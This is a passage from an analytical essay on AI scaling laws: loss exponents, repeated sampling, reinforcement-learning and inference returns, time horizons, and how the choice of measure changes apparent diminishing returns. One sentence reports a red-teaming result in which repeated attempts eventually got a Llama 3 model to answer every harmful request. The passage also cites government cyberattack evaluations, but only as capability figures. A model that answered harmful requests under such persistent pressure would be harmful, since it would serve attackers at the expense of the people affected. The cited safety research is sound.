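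In a simple version of this argument, the frequency of the *k*-th most common pattern is proportional to *k*^(−(1+*a*)). With *a* = 0.34, the thousandth pattern is about 22 times rarer than the hundredth. A model that has learned the first *n* patterns still makes errors on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to *n*^(−*a*). If every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with model size as *N*^(−*a*). Loss falls more slowly with data. A model has to see a pattern several times to learn it, so learning the *n*-th pattern takes data in proportion to *n*^(1+*a*), and loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)). If *a* is 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for model size, the exponent for data should be 0.25. The original estimate was close, at 0.28, but the re-estimate was 0.37. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their theory on artificial datasets and found tentative support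 for it in language models.

Debowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the scaling law from older regularities in language, starting with Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The derivation needs extra assumptions at each step and does not explain why the uncertainty in natural text follows a power law.

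A sharper test is to predict the exponent before training anything. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for data, using two properties of a body of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, as *n*^(−*β*). (This *β* is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) Random noise in the measured correlations shrinks with the square root of the amount of text, so a model trained on *P* tokens can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to *P*^(1/(2*β*)). The other property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as *n*^(−*γ*), where *γ* here describes the text alone. Together they give

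reducible loss ∝ *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*))

The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both agreed well with the losses of models the researchers then trained, and different model designs gave the same exponent on the same text. But these models were learning to use only a few tens of tokens of context. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and the theory has not yet been tested at that scale.

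Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent comes from features shared by all current language models rather than from the data. The main features are the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities and the way a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. By their argument, reducible loss falls as the cube root of the data and as the cube root of the model's size. With *α* and *β* both equal to 1/3, the formula for *γ* gives 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute. This is between the two Chinchilla figures, and they find that their prediction fits both the Chinchilla data and a separately trained family of models.

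The two theories disagree about how a change of text affects the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues expect simple stories and encyclopedia articles to have different exponents, while Liu and Gore expect the text to change mainly the constants in front. The measured difference between the two bodies of text favours Cagnetta and colleagues, but only for small models, and the cube-root law describes only large, well-trained ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists as a puzzle why fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of a model's design.

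### Whether a better method can change the exponent

If the exponent is fixed, better methods can only reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor, and most known improvements do this. When Volkova and colleagues fitted each optimizer separately, the exponents for model size ranged from 0.34 to 0.49. Removing a single training run from the data could shift these estimates considerably, so the range is weak evidence of a large difference in returns. The researchers made much better predictions for models outside the fitted data when they gave all the optimizers the same exponents and treated each optimizer as a multiplier on model size and data.

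*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) provides evidence on the other side, from a simplified model of learning that theorists often use in place of a real network. The exponent for model size was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more elaborate optimizer. With the higher exponent, halving the error would take a model 9 times larger instead of 320 times. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this improvement carries over to large language models, where some evidence suggests that the advantage fades with scale.

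Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, did find a change in the exponent in actual language models. Their method starts with a shallower network and copies some of its middle layers partway through training. A standard model needed 1.30 times as much compute to match it at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. This ratio would have stayed the same if the method had only reduced compute by a constant factor. A larger run, at about 10²¹ FLOP, did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. The advantage grows slowly, though, and corresponds to an exponent only 4 or 5% higher. Halving the reducible loss would then take a little over 70 times as much compute, instead of 88 times.

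## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning

The scaling laws for loss describe *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have added a large second stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks every attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers also use more compute on a finished model, by letting it write a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by running it many times on the same problem. The returns to repeated runs are the easiest to work out, because the model does not change.

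### Many attempts at the same problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated attempts alone could improve the results of that year's models. The problems were two sets of mathematical word problems, theorems to prove in a formal language, programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in published software. The models had up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or 250 at each software bug. The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

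Coverage rose on all five sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. A very small model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on the harder word problems, but it and its larger siblings solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

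With *c* for coverage and *k* for the number of attempts, Brown and colleagues fitted the formula

log *c* ≈ *a* · *k*^*b*

where *a* and *b* are both negative, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. The fits are rougher than those for loss, especially on the formal proofs.

The two SWE-bench Lite results are enough to estimate *a* and *b*. The result for one attempt gives *a* = ln 0.159 = −1.84. For 250 attempts, ln 0.56 = −0.58, so 250^*b* = 0.58/1.84 = 0.315, and *b* is about −0.21. As a check, the formula predicts 27% coverage from five attempts, compared with the 30% that Brown and colleagues measured. Solving for *k* gives the number of attempts needed for other levels of coverage, though anything beyond 250 attempts is extrapolation.

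| Coverage | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 40% | 28 |
| 50% | 106 |
| 60% | 460 |
| 70% | 2,500 |
| 80% | 24,000 |
| 90% | 870,000 |

Between 20% and 60%, each gain of ten percentage points takes about four times as many attempts, so returns are close to logarithmic. Above 60%, the number of attempts needed grows much faster, and going from 80% to 90% takes 36 times as many.

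This is odd, because repeated attempts work very well on any single problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that they all fail falls exponentially as *k* grows. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on each attempt, 14 attempts per fault would fix 90% of the faults.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to how difficulty is spread across problems. A problem with a 1% success rate needs 69 attempts for an even chance of a solution, and one with a 0.1% success rate needs 693. The easy problems are solved early, leaving the very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that coverage follows the power law when the share of problems with a success rate below *p* shrinks as a power of *p*,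 with the same exponent. With an exponent of 0.21, about 62 of every 100 problems with success rates below 1% also have success rates below 0.1%. They found such a tail of hard problems in real data, and an exception that fits the theory. When researchers repeatedly tried to trick one Llama 3 model into answering harmful requests, every request eventually worked, so there was no tail and success rose faster than a power law.

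So the poor returns partly reflect which problems a benchmark contains. Someone with a single problem to solve gets much better returns, but usually doesn't know *p* in advance.

A correct attempt is also useful only if someone can recognise it. Tests can check a software repair, but there is no such test for a word problem. On the harder word problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share that one model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

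When checking answers costs little, repeated attempts can save money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost $10.80 in total instead of $51.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning checks answers during training, so a model that has learned to succeed on its first attempt needs no checker afterwards. If the training only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, the trained model would have no advantage over the original once both had enough attempts.

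Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, training raised first-attempt success but lowered coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, but about 13% of its answers followed a strategy that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one.

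In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tries to separate the gain from reinforcement learning itself from the gain from longer reasoning. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reasons at length, with its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, which Ord assumes was its starting point. Ord draws a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths and measures how far below it the older model falls. Ord credits that distance, the gain at equal length, to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long.

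| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested the newer model with its reasoning switched off and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord points out that the model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so their figure for training included some of the benefit of length.

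Ord's division is sensible for tracking costs, since a company pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. It is less clear as an account of what caused the gain, because Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long reasoning, so most of the gain needed both. The comparison also covers only one company's first reasoning model, and Ord notes that the more important test would compare successive generations of reasoning models.

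### How the two kinds of compute compare

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord attempts part of that comparison with OpenAI's published charts. On the o1 charts, 100 times the inference compute raised the score on the AIME exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, for o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. In the middle of the range, that amounts to

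*P* = *a* + 30 · log₁₀ *I* + 15 · log₁₀ *R*

where *P* is the score in points, *I* is the inference compute per question and *R* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Because the second slope is half the first, a given gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Ten times the reinforcement learning buys what about three times the reasoning buys, and 10,000 times buys what 100 times buys. As a check, Ord notes that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, though Ord had to assume that its training had grown tenfold again.

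Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, using outside estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT model to the next, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings only half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute, matching that step would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. One reason for such poor returns is that each attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, is marked only right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token.

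The figure of a million is much rougher than the factor of three. It is the product of two uncertain exchange rates, and Ord had to infer the scale of the unnumbered compute axes on the o1 charts. The formula also assumes that the slope for reinforcement learning is the same whichever model the training starts from.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, as in Ord's formula, but the amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on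 mathematical text. If the pattern holds for frontier models, better pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive, and a slope measured on o1 would understate the returns for its successors.

### Ceilings on a single training run

Since scores stop at 100%, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve instead of a straight line:

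*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of test problems the model solves, *R*₀ is its starting level, *A* is the ceiling and *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The model has made half of its possible gain when *C* reaches *C*_mid, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The experiments took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, the curve closely predicted the second half.

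For their best method, *B* was about 2. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes a run from 10% to 90% of its possible gain, and a further tenfold increase adds less than 10 percentage points. Returns within one run therefore eventually become worse than logarithmic.

However, the ceiling can move. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and repeat runs suggested an error of only about 2 points. Longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Developers can therefore keep improving their models by starting new runs with better methods or larger models, and a chart that joins successive models could look straight even though each run flattens.

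It is hard to tell how close an unfinished run is to its ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to each of two runs and found the two fits almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems flattened as the S-curve predicted.

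### Newer models make better use of long reasoning

If reinforcement learning mainly taught models to use more tokens, later models should gain more than earlier ones from a larger token budget. *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, finds that they do. It measures a model's *time horizon*, here the time a human needs for cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in horizons across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

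On this measure, 20 times the tokens allowed tasks 7 times as long, a much better return than a few points on a benchmark. Some of the extra cost comes from the tasks being larger, and larger tasks take people longer too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only when it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI describes the tokens an agent needs as roughly proportional to human working time, but its round figures rise faster than that: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The effect on the cost of an hour's work also depends on token prices.

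Newer models also perform much better on the same token budget. In a simulated attack on a company's network, AISI gave seven models 10 million tokens each. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Across that test and a second one on an industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by at most 59%. Changing the model mattered far more than a tenfold increase in reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent gains come mostly from longer reasoning. The gains between models also reflect better pretraining and everything else the companies changed, so they do not measure the return to reinforcement learning alone.

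Better models don't necessarily solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers seven benchmarks, attributes newer models' gains at large budgets mainly to their solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Extra compute helps much less where a model can't check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

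### Catching up with pretraining

Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little compute at first because developers had done so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put the amount used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A developer starting from that share can do ten times as much reinforcement learning while increasing the combined total by only about a third. The table holds pretraining constant at 1 unit.

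| Reinforcement learning before and after | Total training compute before and after | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's formula, every row of the table brings the same gain. The increase in the first row adds 9% to total training compute and saves the company from tripling the length of every answer, which Ord calls a great deal. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, and that a second such increase was not feasible.

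When this catch-up ends, scaling reinforcement learning returns to ordinary prices, but progress need not stop. If reinforcement learning and pretraining start out equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5-fold, which takes about 13 months at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures. The increase may still be worth buying. It adds 4.5 times the old training cost, once, while tripling the reasoning adds twice the old cost of running the model over its lifetime. If Ord's exchange rate between the two holds, more training is cheaper for any model that costs over 2.25 times as much to run over its lifetime as to train, provided the training doesn't itself lengthen the answers.

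Developers may also stop shifting compute towards reinforcement learning before it matches pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% of the total for a small model and 28% for a larger one with a larger budget. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord suggested that a sensible division between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference might be 3:1:2, which would make reinforcement learning a quarter of training compute. A company that began with reinforcement learning at 1% of pretraining compute would reach that ratio after a 33-fold increase. From then on, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

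The leading companies rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain whether they now use as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning compute had already matched its pretraining compute. In February 2026 Ord thought that developers in general would need to increase reinforcement learning compute by roughly another factor of ten to reach equality, and could perhaps afford one more tenfold increase after that.

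The results published in 2026 show no clear slowdown. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, both for single attempts and for the best of 16. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always mean more tokens per answer. Meta does not say what share of the model's training compute went to reinforcement learning.

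In November 2026, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index also still showed the faster growth of the reasoning era, but that growth rate is an average since September 2024 and could hide a recent slowdown. Benchmarks may also overstate progress in this period. Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that a program can check and that companies care enough about to train, so scores on such tasks are now a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than they were when pretraining drove most of the progress.

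## How the choice of measure changes the apparent returns

The critics' first premise is that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying the inputs. But researchers measure the same models on scales that space them very differently, so gains that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another.

### One model on four scales

Suppose a developer trains a series of models by the same method, each with ten times as much compute as the one before. The table shows how these invented models do on four measures.

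| Compute | Benchmark accuracy | Elo rating | Strength | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 24% | 200 | 3.2 | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 50% | 400 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 76% | 600 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| 10,000 | 91% | 800 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100,000 | 97% | 1,000 | 316 | 5 hours |
| 1 million | 99% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 17 hours |

*Strength* here comes from the Bradley-Terry model of contests, which gives every player a positive number *γ*. Player 1 beats player 2 with probability

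*γ*₁ / (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂)

Each player's chance of winning is proportional to their strength *γ*, as if each held *γ* lottery tickets and a single draw decided the game. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. The Elo rating used in chess expresses strength on a logarithmic scale, as 400 · log₁₀ *γ*. A player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of games, whether the players are beginners or champions.

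In the table, strength grows as the square root of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 Elo points. We can also treat a benchmark question as an opponent. If the questions have a strength of 10, a model of strength *γ* answers a share *γ*/(*γ* + 10) of them correctly. This share follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The last column shows METR's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by the time people need, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The table assumes that the time horizon also grows as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.5. This assumption is rough but realistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits two formulas that together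 imply an exponent of about 0.6 for models trained by the same method, or between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on the model family.

Going from 10,000 to 1 million units of compute adds 8 points of accuracy, which makes progress look as if it is ending. The same increase adds 400 Elo points, as much as any earlier hundredfold increase, and 15 hours to the time horizon, far more than all the earlier increases together. Returns diminish in every column, since ten times the compute never produces ten times the result, but they diminish much faster in some columns than in others.

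Measured by playing strength, the returns to compute in real games sometimes don't diminish at all. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models through self-play on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The models' ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they played perfectly. Strength therefore followed a power law with an exponent of 500/400, or 1.25, so ten times the compute made a program about 18 times as strong. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found an exponent of only 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, and could not explain the difference. They also found that a network's loss was a poor guide to how its playing strength would scale.

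Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Critics associate this kind of brute force with logarithmic returns, but the returns depend on the measure. The tallest of 100 random people is only about one standard deviation taller than the tallest of 10. Yet the larger group would have the tallest person ten times out of eleven, because its odds of winning are proportional to its size.

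### From fewer errors to longer tasks

A time horizon can grow quickly while accuracy hardly moves, because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and a single error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. To find the longest task it can finish with a target success rate *q*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

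*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −ln *q* / *e*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% makes the longest task it can complete about ten times longer. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% does the same, though that gain would barely change a benchmark score. Requiring a higher success rate on the whole task shortens the longest feasible task by about the same factor at each level of accuracy, so the tenfold increases remain.

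In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress seem to have slowed when it hasn't. They also tested how long real models could work without making an error. They gave each model a list of common words, each with an assigned number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, but even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

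By the formula, a limit of 15 steps implies about 95% accuracy per step, well below what the models managed at the start. Their accuracy fell as they went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. So the assumption of a constant error rate fails for some models, which complete shorter tasks than their accuracy on the first step would suggest. A model that corrects its mistakes can complete longer tasks.

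When Sinha and colleagues asked leading models to carry out many steps in one go, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. If each model succeeds at its length 50% of the time, GPT-5 makes errors on 0.03% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on 0.16%. On a test of single steps, both models would score 100% after rounding to the nearest percentage point.

The formula doesn't give the compute needed to reduce errors. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, doubling the length of task a model can complete would take 49 to 88 times the compute, depending on which version of the Chinchilla law one uses. The exponent of 0.6 implies about three times the compute. Either models improve much faster at steps of real work than at predicting the next token, or human working time is a poor measure of the number of steps, or the estimate of 0.6 is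 too high.

### Whether cheap models catch up

The choice of measure also matters for whether a large budget buys a lasting lead. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will erase it. They imagine one developer who always spends $1,000 on training a model, and another who starts with $1,000 and multiplies the amount by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). The first developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year and the second's about 14 times. The difference between their losses is

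1070 · *C*₁^(−0.155) − 1070 · *C*₂^(−0.155)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the effective compute of the cheap and the expensive model. The floor under the loss is the same for both, so it cancels out. Both remaining terms shrink towards zero, and so eventually does the gap. With these figures it peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when the big spender has 70 times the compute. After ten years the big spender has more than 300,000 times the compute and a lead of only 0.09.

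Their market evidence was mixed. The best models in a fixed, low price range had moved much closer to the best models overall, but when they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They were also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data, because it assumes every model learns to predict the same body of text.

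A year later Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier paper, showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. If a measure rises with compute but has an upper limit, the two developers always converge, because both approach the same limit. If it has no upper limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This second result assumes that the measure grows fairly smoothly.)

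The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially, say as *a*^*t* for one and *b*^*t* for the other. Taking the logarithm once gives *t* · ln *a* and *t* · ln *b*, which move further apart but keep a fixed ratio. Taking it again turns that ratio into a fixed difference, ln(ln *b*/ln *a*), which is about 0.66 when compute grows by factors of 3.9 and 14 a year. A measure that grows like log log *C* therefore keeps the developers a constant distance apart. It grows extremely slowly, since squaring the compute adds only 0.69.

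Elo ratings and time horizons can grow far faster than that. If the two developers trained models like those in the first table, the bigger spender's lead would widen by about 110 Elo points each year, and the ratio between their time horizons would nearly double. Both would end up close to 100% on the benchmark.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code after each piece that would take a human a few hours, and wants every piece to be right. The other wants to hand the AI the longest task it can complete with a tolerable failure rate. Suppose each piece takes 100 steps, a cheap model makes one error in 10,000 steps, and an expensive model makes one in 100,000. The first engineer gets 99.0% of pieces right with the cheap model and 99.9% with the expensive one, and may not want to pay for the difference. The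 second engineer can hand over tasks of about 6,900 steps to the cheap model and 69,000 to the expensive one at a 50% success rate.

Even the first engineer might prefer the expensive model if a single failure did enough harm, because it fails a tenth as often. "0.9 points better" and "ten times as reliable" both describe the same data, and which one matters depends on how the code will be used. Similarly, an ordinary phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is no use to people who only want to beat human players, but it still helps people who enter programs in tournaments against each other.

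A measure with no upper limit in theory can still have one in practice. The definition of Elo sets no maximum rating, but in Hex and Connect Four ratings stopped rising when the programs reached perfect play. Nobody knows how far away such a limit is for software engineering or scientific research. The theorems also describe the distant future, and a gap can widen for years before it starts to close.

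### Whether capability has a unit

All four measures could be imperfect readings of some underlying capability, in which case only the shape of that capability's growth would matter. Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is an attempt to measure it. In the method that Ho and colleagues describe, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*M* − *D*)))

where *M* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability, and *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data for the fit included neither dates nor compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, and capability also rose in line with the logarithm of training compute.

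The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It says that in theory a 10-point rise is equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This amounts to calling the index an *interval scale*, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in what is measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

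In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. The index climbs steadily while time horizons rise faster and faster, but Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for recent models correspond to a time horizon that becomes about seven times longer each year. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

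Lewis doubts that either picture is true. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The time people take may also exaggerate differences in ability. METR's engineers did some tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the outsiders it hired for comparison, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

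The index has a different weakness because its intervals come from the assumed curve. On a benchmark with *s* = 1, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at both ends fitted the data about equally well when Ho and colleagues used it instead of the curve. Lewis accepts that this substitution would barely change the broad trend. The more serious problem is the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores can show which models are better but not by how much.

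The tests also change along with the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis suggests that this may explain some of the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon. The newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which fits this explanation, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress nearly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

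Six months before Lewis, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) made a similar complaint in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. If a model learns one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems in a set of 300, its score jumps by 20 percentage points, and the chart can't show whether the model became much better at mathematics or only learned that one skill.

One answer to these objections is that a scale is justified if it makes the regularities simple. Benchmark curves are roughly symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which makes that logarithm a natural unit for capability, and on that scale capability has grown steadily. A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature once had the same problem, because different ways of measuring it give scales that agree only at the points where people set them to agree. Physicists solved it with a theory of heat, but AI has no comparable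 theory. The symmetry is also only approximate. When Fogelson and colleagues derive a benchmark curve from the power law for loss, they get an S-curve that is not symmetrical even on a logarithmic axis, and real scores are too noisy to show which shape is right.

Units that already mean something are a better choice than a unit of general capability. Vaintrob has fewer concerns about hours of human work, an AI agent's profits and Elo ratings than about typical benchmark scores. Lewis agrees about games, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. This doesn't apply to other skills. A model that beats a rival on 99.9% of coding tests has odds of about 1,000 to one, but it isn't 1,000 times better at coding. Money is the natural unit for an investor, and hours of work have a practical meaning because employers pay for labour by the hour. However, a model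 that can complete eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work in a real job.

Lewis also grants that the scale is not completely arbitrary, because people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. Most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. But even comparisons of this kind are difficult to make about AI capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive.

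### What "diminishing returns" can mean without a unit

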